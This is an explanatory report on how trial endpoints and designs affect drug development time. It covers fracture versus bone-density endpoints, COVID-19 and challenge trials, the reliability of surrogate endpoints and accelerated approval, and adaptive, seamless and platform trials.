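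People in the industry blame the trials. The head of Entera Bio, a small company with an osteoporosis drug in development, told the Institute for Progress that a fracture trial would be too expensive for a company of its size. Dennis Black, one of the researchers who campaigned for a faster endpoint, said in AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials* that developing new therapies had become "just not feasible for drug companies". Both had reasons to want cheaper trials, and there are other explanations. Doctors already have older drugs that work fairly well, and romosozumab sold poorly because of its price, its injections and a warning about heart risks. But research on cancer drugs that Teslo cites also suggests that long trials discourage investment. It estimated that cutting a year from the time to market raised investment by 7% to 23%. In December 2025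 the FDA (2025) agreed to accept a 24-month change in hip bone density in place of fractures, so companies may no longer have to wait for fractures to occur.

### COVID-19 vaccines: common events and a large effect

The COVID-19 vaccine trials of 2020 had almost every advantage that the osteoporosis trials lacked. Pfizer and BioNTech began their phase 3 trial on July 27 and enrolled about 43,500 people. On November 18 they reported 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Moderna started its trial the same day as Pfizer and BioNTech, with about 30,400 people, and on November 30 it reported 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. Both vaccines prevented about 95% of cases.

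The companies had planned for much weaker vaccines. A trial needs about 50 cases to show that a vaccine with 60% efficacy has any effect. But the FDA wanted strong evidence that efficacy was above 30%, so a trial had to distinguish a hazard ratio of 0.4 from one of 0.7. Using the ratio of those two numbers in Schoenfeld's formula gives about 134 cases. Moderna planned for 151 and Pfizer for 164.

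Cases accumulated quickly in Pfizer's trial because of the pandemic. People in its placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 7% a year, some 14 times the rate of hip fractures in Merck's placebo group. A trial loses this advantage when the epidemic fades. An Ebola vaccine trial in Liberia in 2015 planned to enroll about 28,000 people, but it stopped at 1,500 and could not measure efficacy because there were too few new cases.

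By November the vaccine makers were waiting for safety data. The FDA would not consider emergency authorization until they had followed at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. Pfizer's doses were three weeks apart, so even if all 43,500 people had enrolled on July 27, the company could not have met that requirement before mid-October. It applied on November 20, so ten times as many volunteers could have saved a few weeks at most. The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11, four and a half months after the trial began.

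The speed left open how long the protection would last. Pfizer's vaccine prevented 96% of cases in the first two months after the second dose but only 84% between four and six months. Enrolling more people could not have revealed the second figure by November 2020.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them under medical supervision. More than half of the placebo group can fall ill within days, so researchers don't have to wait a year for a few people in every hundred to catch the disease.

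The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 based largely on such a trial. Researchers gave 134 volunteers a drink containing live cholera bacteria. Of the 66 who had received a placebo, 39 developed moderate or severe diarrhea, compared with 2 of the 35 vaccinated ten days earlier and 4 of the 33 vaccinated three months earlier. The vaccine therefore gave 90% protection at ten days and 80% at three months. Infecting volunteers deliberately meant researchers didn't have to wait for them to catch cholera naturally, but they still had to wait three months after vaccination to measure protection at that point.

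Results from a challenge trial may not carry over to ordinary life, because the researchers choose the dose of the germ, the volunteers and the definition of illness. When researchers in Oxford tested a typhoid vaccine this way, it prevented 55% of infections by the trial's main definition, and 87% by a stricter one that was closer to how clinics diagnose typhoid. A later trial of about 20,000 children in Nepal found 82% protection after a year. The Oxford trial correctly showed that the vaccine worked, but its main result underestimated how well it would protect the children in Nepal.

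Challenge trials are also too small to find rare side effects. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 5,000, a trial of 100 people has about a 2% chance of including a case. Other studies have to supply the safety data, which took longer to collect than the efficacy data for the COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers can ethically infect people only when the illness is mild, short or reliably treatable, so they usually choose healthy young adults. These volunteers may respond differently from the old or sick people who most need protection.

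Preparation also takes time. Britain announced a COVID-19 challenge program in October 2020, but researchers first had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and get ethical approval. They infected the first volunteer in March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public. That study used 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 to find a dose that would reliably cause infection.

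## How much time do surrogate endpoints save, and how often do they mislead?

Researchers use a surrogate endpoint to judge a drug before most patients have reached the outcome that matters to them. In cancer that outcome is usually death, which trials report as overall survival, the time from entering the trial to death from any cause. The two common surrogates are progression-free survival (the time until the tumor grows past a set threshold or the patient dies) and response rate (the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount).

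*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 trials, including one of the prostate cancer drug abiraterone that measured both progression and survival. In the control group, the median time to progression or death was 14.8 months, and median survival was 36.5 months. Abiraterone raised these medians to 33 and 53.3 months, a larger effect on progression than on survival. If events occurred at a constant rate within each group, the hazard ratios were about 0.45 for progression and 0.68 for death. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial with 90% power would then need about 65 progression events to detect the effect on progression, or 290 deaths to detect the effect on survival.

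Other surrogates save time because they can be measured in every participant. Few of the women in Merck's osteoporosis trial broke a hip, but a scan can measure bone density in all of them.

Overall survival is also an imperfect measure. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, points out that patients whose cancer progresses usually go on to other treatments, which can hide a real difference between the groups. Survival can also overstate a drug's benefit. In the abiraterone trial, 78% of control patients who had further treatment never received abiraterone, although earlier trials had shown that it lengthens life at a later stage of the disease. Van de Weerdt and colleagues think this exaggerated the benefit of taking it early.

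### How a drug can improve the surrogate and not the patient

A surrogate may predict the outcome without causing it. People with high HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so several companies developed drugs to raise it. One of these drugs, evacetrapib, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 people, but those who took it had as many cardiovascular events as those on placebo.

A drug can also do harm that the surrogate does not measure. Ellenberg describes trials from 1960 to 1975 that tested the hormone diethylstilbestrol against prostate cancer. High doses shrank tumors and delayed progression, but men on a low dose or a placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart.

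A surrogate endpoint can mislead when a drug's benefit wears off. Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, raised the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In a large trial called Concorde, people without symptoms who started the drug immediately had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but over three years the two groups became ill and died at about the same rate. HIV becomes resistant to zidovudine when patients take it alone.

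Surrogate endpoints can also mislead when they are measured poorly. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) discusses a breast cancer trial in which the drug everolimus appeared to delay progression by 6.5 months but did not lengthen survival. Many patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects, and the analysis stopped counting some of them. If the patients it stopped counting were the sickest, the drug would look better than it was. Kemp and Prasad report that the apparent delay in progression can vanish under different assumptions about those patients.

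A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. In Ellenberg's example, interferon gamma prevented serious infections in people with a rare immune disorder but did not change the laboratory markers through which doctors thought it worked.

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint is from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. In 1987 CAST, which was funded by the US government, began testing whether three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, also prevented deaths. Patients first tried a drug knowing which one it was. Only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

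In April 1989, after less than two years of counting deaths had shown that encainide and flecainide were killing people, the investigators stopped giving both drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Every patient who died on the drugs had earlier responded well by the surrogate. The drugs probably killed patients by slowing electrical signals in the heart, which can trigger a fatal rhythm in muscle damaged by a heart attack. Investigators later stopped moricizine too, after 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo.

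### What counts as proof that a surrogate works

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined an ideal surrogate as one for which a test of the drug's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the true outcome. Statisticians usually check this with four criteria. The drug has to affect the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate has to predict the true outcome. Finally, the surrogate has to capture the drug's whole effect, so that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction:

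f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Here T is the true outcome, S the surrogate, Z the treatment and f the probability distribution of the outcome. The CAST drugs fail badly to meet this rule, since patients taking them had fewer extra heartbeats but more deaths.

It is very hard to prove that a surrogate meets the last criterion. If a trial finds no remaining effect of treatment, the trial may only have been too small to detect one. The test also requires a trial in which the drug changed the true outcome, and surrogates are meant to avoid the wait for that result.

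According to Kemp and Prasad, the method that best suits regulators compares many trials. Each randomized trial is one point on a graph that plots the drug's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome. Researchers fit a line to the points and calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain.

Patients whose tumors shrink tend to outlive patients whose tumors do not, but the first group may have had milder cancers to begin with. Comparing randomized groups largely rules out that explanation, so a correlation across patients cannot replace such a comparison.

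Researchers have not agreed on how high R² must be for a surrogate to be good enough (Zhang, Pilar and colleagues, 2020, *Endpoint surrogacy in oncology Phase 3 randomised controlled trials*). IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing treatments, has one of the strictest rules. It accepts a surrogate if the 95% confidence interval for the correlation R lies entirely at or above 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and rejects one if the whole interval is at or below 0.7 (an R² of 0.49). Osteoporosis researchers used an R² of 0.65 as a benchmark, and a review that Zhang and colleagues discuss used 0.6. Diastolic blood pressure, which regulators have accepted for decades, has an R² of only 0.58 for predicting strokes, according to the Institute for Progress.

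Some cancer surrogates predict a drug's effect on survival very well. Across 15 trials of treatment after colon cancer surgery, a drug's effect on the time until the cancer returned or the patient died explained about 90% of the variation in its effect on survival. But Kemp and Prasad cite a review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival, in which 52% had a correlation of 0.7 or less and only 23% reached 0.85. Of 55 cancer approvals that the FDA based on surrogates from 2009 to 2014, 36 used a surrogate that nobody had validated across trials.

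A validated surrogate may also fail for a new type of drug. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* warns that evidence from chemotherapy trials does not automatically apply to checkpoint inhibitors, immunotherapies that remove restraints on the immune system, because the two types of drug affect tumors differently.

Every point on the graph is a finished trial that measured the outcome the surrogate is supposed to replace. Those trials took the full time, so the surrogate speeds up the testing of later drugs but usually helps the first drug of its kind very little. Validating a surrogate for lifespan, such as a biological-age clock, would require running trials until many participants had died.

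### HIV viral load

Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, became an accepted surrogate within a few years, partly because researchers could measure it in stored blood from people whose outcomes were already known. In 1996 John Mellors and colleagues measured it in frozen samples taken from 180 men in the mid-1980s for a long-running study. Within five years, AIDS had developed in 8% of the quarter of men with the lowest viral loads and 62% of the quarter with the highest.

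CD4 counts had also predicted who would become ill, so researchers still needed trials that compared treatments. A trial published in 1997 added the drug indinavir to two older drugs for 1,156 people with advanced infection. After a median of 38 weeks, 6% of those on three drugs had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two. Adding the third drug also reduced viral load much further. Scientists from the FDA, universities and companies then pooled data from more than 5,000 trial patients and found that larger falls in viral load were associated with less disease. The FDA later accepted viral load at 24 weeks for accelerated approval and at 48 weeks for full approval.

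Viral load has several advantages over CD4 counts. The virus causes the disease, the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, and a rising viral load reveals drug resistance early. CD4 counts can rise without any benefit to the patient. In two trials reported in 2009, CD4 counts rose in people with HIV who received the immune-system protein interleukin-2, but over about seven years they had about as many AIDS-related illnesses and deaths as the control groups.

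Better HIV treatment has made viral load more necessary as a surrogate endpoint, because so few treated people now develop AIDS that a trial counting cases would have to be enormous. Viral load doesn't measure side effects, so researchers have to look for those separately.

### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Doctors had used bone density since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial had measured it, which should have made it easier to validate. But regulators were cautious because, in a 1990 trial, fluoride increased bone density in the spine by about a third without reducing spinal fractures. The Institute for Progress explains that fluoride changes the mineral itself, making bone denser but more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that their drugs reduced fractures.

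In 2013 a group of academics founded the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE). They planned to combine individual records from more than 150,000 participants in 50 finished trials. The records belonged to many companies, some of which had merged or sold their drugs, and each transfer required legal negotiations. The researchers worked on the project alongside their regular jobs, with about $2 million over more than a decade. They finished assembling and analyzing the data in 2018.

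For both spinal fractures and fractures elsewhere in the skeleton, at least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65. The R² for hip fractures was lower, partly because they are rare. SABRE therefore also calculated a surrogate threshold effect, which *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density* defines as the smallest effect on bone density that would predict a significant reduction in fractures. For hip fractures, it was a 3.18% increase in density at the hip. Kemp and Prasad object to such thresholds in general because researchers may try many values until one fits by chance.

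SABRE approached the FDA in 2018, and the agency accepted its full plan in 2022. In March 2024 ASBMR (2024), the American bone research society that supported the project, announced that the FDA would decide within ten months. The FDA took almost 21 months, and on December 19, 2025, it qualified the change in total hip density at 24 months as a surrogate for phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Five months earlier, it had given one company, Entera Bio, permission to use bone density in its main trial.

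SABRE spent none of those 12 years following new patients. Dennis Black, one of its leaders, told the Institute for Progress that more staff would have sped up the data collection, and the FDA's review took even longer. The unavoidable wait was in the original trials, which had finished before SABRE could use them. Companies had little reason to pay for faster work because any competitor can use a qualified surrogate. Teslo suggests that AI could find and test better surrogates across many trials, but argues that scattered data, weak funding and slow regulation would still delay them.

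Most of the benefit of measuring bone density instead of fractures will come from smaller trials. The FDA estimates that fracture trials take two to five years, so a 24-month bone density measurement saves up to three years of follow-up and sometimes none. The Institute for Progress had expected trials of under 18 months. SABRE also examined measurements at 12 and 18 months in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, but the FDA qualified only the 24-month measurement. Kawaguchi reports that simulated trials of about 500 people generally reached the same conclusion from bone density as from fractures. Merck's odanacatib trial was more than 30 times that size. The cost of a trial could fall from more than $500 million to less than $100 million.

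A smaller trial gives less information about harm. The strokes that ended odanacatib's development showed up in a trial of more than 16,000 women, and a trial of 500 would almost certainly have missed the difference in stroke rates. Kawaguchi adds that a drug with a new mechanism may need further evidence, since SABRE's data come from existing kinds of drugs. The FDA's decision applies to average differences between groups of patients, so a woman whose bone density rises cannot conclude that she will avoid a fracture.

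### How much time surrogates save in cancer trials

*Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) compared the trials behind 188 uses of 107 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2017. It measured each trial from its first enrollment to the cutoff date for the data that supported approval. If the cutoff date was missing, it estimated the trial's length by adding the typical time to the event to the enrollment period.

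| Endpoint behind approval | Share of approvals | Median trial length | Time saved after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 38% | 25 months | 19 months |
| Progression-free survival | 34% | 31 months | 11 months |
| Overall survival or patients' own reports | 28% | 33 months | – |

The median lengths cover drugs for advanced cancer. Without adjustment, progression-free survival saved only two months, which could be due to chance. The larger estimate comes from a model that compares trials with the same enrollment rate and number of earlier treatments. Companies used progression-free survival most often to test a patient's first treatment for advanced cancer, when any endpoint takes longer to reach. The 95% confidence intervals are 5 to 17 months for progression-free survival and 13 to 25 months for response rate.

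If every drug had needed evidence on survival or patients' own reports, the average approval would have taken about 11 months longer, which is also the figure for progression-free survival alone. Typical development time would have risen from 7.3 to 8.2 years. The estimate covers only successful drugs, and the model could not fully account for how quickly different cancers kill.

Companies may also use some of the time saved to reach a larger market. Kemp and Prasad compare trials of two breast cancer drugs. The T-DM1 trial measured survival in patients whose cancer had returned or progressed after treatment. Pertuzumab's main trial measured progression in newly diagnosed patients, who are a larger market. Both trials took about three and a half years from first enrollment to results.

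Chen told the medical news site the limbic that the extra time was "not a long time to wait for more definite data", though many people with advanced cancer would not live that long.

Accelerated approval can save more than 11 months because companies can sell a drug before they finish a phase 3 trial. US law lets the FDA grant full approval on a surrogate known to predict benefit and accelerated approval on one "reasonably likely" to do so (Zhang and colleagues). In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 102 cancer uses that the FDA later converted from accelerated to regular approval. The original evidence for 86 of them was a response rate, and the median trial had only 143 patients. The median time from accelerated to regular approval was 3.1 years, which is consistent with their statement that the program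 has brought important drugs to market about three years earlier than traditional approval.

Some of those 3.1 years may not be a real saving, because a company that can already sell its drug has less reason to hurry the trial whose results might lead to the drug's withdrawal.

### What later trials found

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, and companies that use it must run confirmatory trials afterward. Three groups have counted how often cancer drugs approved on a surrogate later showed a benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, so that each drug had at least five years for its confirmatory trial. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 2012 to 2020. Kemp and Prasad describe an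 older count that also included full approvals.

| Count | Benefit counted | Approvals | Shown | Not shown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp and Prasad | Survival | 36 | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Liu and colleagues | Survival or quality of life | 46 | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| Naci and colleagues | Survival | 90 | 27 | 30 | 33 |

The drugs with no proven survival benefit did not all fail. Patients in the control group may have received the same drug later, which can hide a survival benefit, and a drug that delays symptoms can be worthwhile without lengthening life. However, of the 18 drugs in the oldest count that did not improve survival, only one improved quality of life.

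The FDA often grants full approval without evidence of either benefit. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report from the American Association for Cancer Research, and its companion coverage of the same study say that the agency converted 63% of the 46 accelerated approvals to full approval and companies withdrew 22%. The 29 conversions exceed the number of drugs with a proven benefit by at least nine. A confirmatory trial can itself use a surrogate. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* (Schnog, Samson and colleagues, 2021) gives a count of 93 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2017, in which 19 confirmatory trials measured the original surrogate again and 20 measured a different one.

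Bevacizumab is an example of withdrawal working as intended. In 2008 the FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer after a trial in which it delayed progression by 5.9 months. Later trials found a smaller delay, no improvement in survival and more side effects. By the time the agency revoked the approval in 2011, patients had been able to take the drug for breast cancer for more than three years.

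During the period that Liu and colleagues examined, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Tibau and colleagues found that the median time to full approval was 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not. A long delay is therefore a warning sign, although it does not prove that a drug is useless.

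Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed up conversion to full approval considerably. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Part of the difference could come from the drugs themselves, since companies may start early with the ones they trust most.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval, or begin within a set period afterward. The law also lets the agency withdraw drugs more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024). It is too early to measure the law's effect, because confirmation typically takes about three years and results are only now coming due for the first drugs approved under the new rules. The counts above cover earlier approvals.

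### Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

Brain scans can show an antibody clearing amyloid within months, while measuring patients' decline takes at least 18 months. Researchers still dispute whether clearing amyloid is a good surrogate for slower decline.

Biogen stopped its two phase 3 trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, one trial showed 22% less decline at the high dose, or 0.39 points on the 18-point scale that the lecanemab trial also used. The other showed no benefit. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted to accept the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, because the drug removed amyloid and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Three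 advisers resigned over the decision. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the trial, so nobody learned whether the FDA's judgment was right.

At the time, evidence from other drugs that lowering amyloid slows Alzheimer's disease was weak. Verubecestat, which blocks amyloid production, cut amyloid levels in spinal fluid by more than 60% but did not slow decline, and in one trial patients taking it did slightly worse than those on placebo. In 2021 Sarah Ackley and colleagues pooled 14 trials of drugs that target amyloid and found no clear relationship between how much a drug lowered amyloid and how patients' thinking changed.

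Lecanemab and donanemab later did slow decline modestly. People who favor the surrogate argue that earlier drugs removed too little amyloid or acted too late. The antibody gantenerumab fits that explanation: it cleared less amyloid than its maker expected and failed in two large trials. Skeptics can accept this and still object that the surrogate doesn't predict whether patients will notice a difference. The surrogate also doesn't measure the brain swelling and bleeding that these antibodies can cause.

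Using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint saved Eisai very little time with lecanemab. The FDA granted accelerated approval in January 2023, more than three months after Eisai announced positive results from the 18-month trial, and full approval followed in July. Few patients could get the drug in those six months, because Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, paid for anti-amyloid antibodies with only accelerated approval if the patient was in a clinical trial.

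### Is earlier access worth the failures?

Defenders of accelerated approval argue that some failures are unavoidable if dying patients are to get good drugs sooner. If every drug approved this way were later confirmed to work, the FDA would probably be asking for too much evidence at the start. Ellenberg made a similar point about AIDS and cancer in 1993, arguing that waiting for survival data can deprive current patients of treatments that work.

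Naci and colleagues estimated this benefit using trial results and Medicare records. They counted about 179,000 patients who received a cancer drug between its accelerated approval and its conversion to full approval, its withdrawal, or the end of 2020. Early access gave them about 76,000 extra years of life, an average of roughly five months each. The estimate assumes that without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the date of full approval. Without it, companies might have finished their trials faster because they couldn't yet sell the drugs, or might have lacked the money to run them.

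Three approvals produced 68% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab and chemotherapy for lung cancer. Of the 90 approvals, 41 did not extend patients' lives, and the model estimated that four shortened them. About 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, compared with a usual US limit of $100,000 to $150,000.

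An average cancer drug also extends life only slightly, even when it works. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, which covers approvals from 2006 to January 2025, found a median survival gain of 2.1 months in the trials that used survival as a main endpoint. Early access to a typical drug is therefore worth much less than early access to one like nivolumab, and a response rate from a small trial may not be enough to tell which kind a new drug is.

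How long confirmation takes affects this balance. Breast cancer drugs without a survival benefit kept their accelerated approval for an average of 36 months, compared with 16 months for drugs with a benefit, so more patients took the drugs that did not lengthen life. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost of each year of life gained fell from about $263,000 to $179,000.

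## Do adaptive, platform and Bayesian trials finish sooner?

A company that has to keep a slow endpoint can still try to save time by changing how it runs the trial. In an adaptive design, investigators set rules in advance for changing the trial's size, groups or stopping point as data arrive. Regulators and drug companies from several regions say in ICH's draft guideline *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) that these designs have high potential to speed up development without lowering standards. The savings measured so far are modest and depend on which part of the trial was slow.

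### Looking at the results early

The most common adaptive design is the group-sequential trial. An independent committee examines the results at one or more planned points and can stop the trial if the drug clearly works or clearly doesn't.

Each extra look at the data gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective by luck. If every look uses the usual 5% test, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8% with two equally spaced looks and 14% with five. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes the data from the previous ones.

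To keep the total at 5%, statisticians divide that 5% among the looks, a method called alpha-spending. They choose a curve that rises from zero at the start of the trial to 5% at the end. At each look, the committee may use only the amount by which the curve has risen since the previous look. The O'Brien-Fleming approach uses very little of the 5% early. With one look halfway and one at the end, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug were useless) has to be below about 0.005 at the first and 0.048 at the second. The Pocock approach uses the same limit, about 0.029, both times. This makes early stopping easier but requires a larger trial if the committee doesn't stop.

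Suppose a company expects a hazard ratio of 0.8. A trial without an early look would need 844 events, and adding a halfway look with O'Brien-Fleming limits raises the maximum only to 850. The committee also stops the trial at halfway if the treated group is doing no better than the control group. As in the earlier example, 10,000 people enroll on the first day and 2% of the control group have an event each year.

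| True hazard ratio | Chance of stopping halfway | Average events | Average length | Length without the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (useless drug) | 50% | 636 | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.8 (as planned) | 32% | 714 | 4.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.65 (stronger) | 95% | 446 | 2.7 years | 5.1 years |

The interim look saves the most time when the company has underestimated its drug, as Merck did with odanacatib. If the drug is only as strong as the company assumed, the trial usually runs to the end. The rule for abandoning weak drugs carries little risk here of stopping an effective one, since it would stop a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.8 only about 1% of the time.

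Stopping early tends to exaggerate the benefit. In this example, the true hazard ratio is 0.8, but the committee can declare success at halfway only if the observed ratio is about 0.76 or lower. The stand-alone abiraterone trial described earlier reported its results in 2017, after about half the planned deaths, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.62, which rose to 0.66 in the final analysis. Stopping early also leaves less information about late side effects.

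The choice of stopping limits can decide whether a trial stops early. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* describes a reanalysis of a myeloma trial that had missed its main goal. The reanalysis added hypothetical interim looks after 33% and 67% of the events. Under O'Brien-Fleming limits the trial would have continued to the end, but under Pocock limits it would have stopped at the second look for lack of benefit. Most group-sequential trials have only a few looks and strict thresholds, according to *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, so many are unlikely to stop early.

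In the example, events keep accumulating after everyone has enrolled, so an early look can save years. It saves much less time in a trial that measures each person after a fixed period. In the average phase 3 trial that Getz and colleagues recorded, enrollment took 508 days, and the last visit came 462 days after the last participant enrolled. If every participant needs 462 days of treatment, half will have finished by day 716 and all by day 970, so a halfway look can save at most 254 days, or half the enrollment period. With a 32% chance of stopping, the average saving is about 80 days. If enrollment had taken only 60 days, the look could save at most 30 days, and everyone would already have enrolled by the time it happened.

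A rerun of two school trials gave a similar result. The trials compared ways of helping schools put a physical activity program into practice, and together took two years and two months. *Bayesian adaptive designs for the optimisation of implementation strategies* estimates that an adaptive version would have reached the same conclusion in about 16 months, some 40% sooner. But 12 of those 16 months were spent waiting for the outcome, and the estimate leaves out the time needed for the interim analysis. Most of the saving seems to come from combining the two trials, since a single trial of all three groups without an interim analysis would have taken 16 to 20 months.

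### Dropping weak groups and changing the odds

A trial of several drugs or doses can finish enrolling sooner by closing the groups that are doing badly. Suppose clinics enroll 50 people a month into five groups, four on drugs and one on placebo, and each group needs 200 people. Enrollment takes 20 months. If the investigators close three drug groups at month 10, each of the two remaining groups gains 25 people a month instead of 10, and enrollment ends at month 14.

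This works only if the investigators have useful results by month 10. When the outcome takes years, they can use a surrogate to choose between groups and keep the slow outcome for the final test. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* (Krendyukov, Singhvi and Zabransky, 2021) gives the FDA's example of a cancer with median survival well over two years. Investigators may adjust the trial's size according to how many tumors shrink, but they still have to judge the drug on survival. A misleading surrogate could lead them to drop the best drug, but it could not by itself get a useless one approved.

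Response-adaptive randomization changes participants' odds of being assigned to each treatment without closing any group. The odds usually start equal. At each interim analysis, statisticians estimate how likely each treatment is to be the best, and new participants become more likely to receive the leading ones.

In a trial with one drug and one control group, unequal odds of assignment generally make the trial longer because it needs more participants for the same power. A two-to-one split takes 12.5% more participants than an equal split, and a three-to-one split takes 33% more. But a larger share of the participants get the better treatment. In a trial with many groups, shifting people toward the promising ones can save time, much as closing the others does. *Adaptations and Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Platform Trials* cites a count of 98 platform trials, of which 32% used response-adaptive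 randomization and 59% kept the odds fixed.

Published reports rarely give enough detail to check how well response adaptive randomisation worked. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* reviewed 64 sets of results from trials that had planned to use the method. In 47 of them, it was unclear whether the investigators had looked at the data when they said they would, and only 14 reported how the odds of being assigned to each treatment changed over time.

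### Joining phase 2 to phase 3

A seamless phase 2/3 trial removes the gap between the phase 2 and phase 3 trials. It starts with a control group and several treatment groups, such as different doses. At a planned interim analysis, the investigators choose the best treatment and continue enrolling people only in that group and the control group. People who enrolled before the analysis can count toward the final result, so fewer are needed afterward.

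Running phases separately can add years of "white space" to cancer drug development, according to *Innovation in Oncology Drug Development*. Closing the phase 2 database, writing the report and starting up phase 3 together take about 400 days, based on averages from Getz and colleagues. A seamless trial could remove most of that time, plus any time the company would have spent deciding what to do next. It saves less if the company would otherwise have prepared phase 3 before the phase 2 report was ready. Investigators also still have to check the data before they choose a treatment.

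Pfizer and BioNTech used a single protocol for all three phases of their US COVID-19 vaccine trial. They vaccinated the first US volunteers in early May 2020, compared two candidate vaccines, and began the large final stage with one of them less than three months later.

A seamless trial also requires the company to choose the patients and endpoint for phase 3 before it has seen the phase 2 results, so it may discover too late that a different choice would have been better. The treatment that looks best at the early stage probably owes some of its lead to chance, and the final analysis has to correct for having selected it on that basis.

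### What comparisons of finished trials show

*Rising protocol design complexity is driving rapid growth in clinical trial data* (2021), from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (CSDD), where Getz works, compares the average length of finished trials by design. The paper draws on 220 protocols completed by the end of 2019, and the comparison uses the 160 in phase 2 or 3. It measures length from protocol approval to database lock.

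| Design | Average length | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 933 days | 249 |
| Traditional | 1,019 days | 456 |
| Master protocol | 1,705 days | 501 |

In a Tufts CSDD report, adaptive trials were on average 86 days (8%) shorter than non-adaptive trials, although they had 45% fewer patients. This comparison could overstate the benefit of adaptive designs if more of the adaptive trials were in phase 2, where trials are shorter and smaller anyway. It could also understate the benefit if more of them were in rare diseases, where enrollment is slow whatever the design. The report does not give the number of trials of each type, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

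The master-protocol figure is even harder to interpret because one protocol can answer several questions. A 1,705-day protocol that tested two drugs would finish sooner than two traditional trials of average length run one after the other, which take 2,038 days, but later than two run at the same time. The master-protocol category covers trials that test one drug in several diseases, trials that test several drugs in one disease, and trials in routine medical practice. The report does not list platform trials separately.

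A more recent study by Purja and Kim, summarized in OncoBriefs' *Adaptive Trials* (2026), examined 421 phase 3 trials in breast and lung cancer that began between 2000 and 2020. Adaptive trials were more likely to reach their main goal and to stop early for success or futility. But after adjustment for some of the differences between trials, they did not reach primary completion (the last measurement of the main outcome) significantly sooner.

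OncoBriefs attributes this to the endpoints, since a flexible protocol cannot make tumors progress or patients die earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because an interim analysis can shorten an event-driven trial. Strict stopping rules may have kept most trials from ending early, and companies may have chosen adaptive designs for trials they expected to be long. An average reduction of a few months would also be hard to detect among trials that differ this much. The higher success rate is also hard to attribute to the design, because companies may use adaptive designs for drugs they have studied more carefully.

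### Platform trials and shared control groups

Mahar, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Platform trials*, define a platform trial as a randomized trial that can add and remove treatments over time under one master protocol. They cite a count of 127 registered platform trials, with 823 groups in total, by July 2022.

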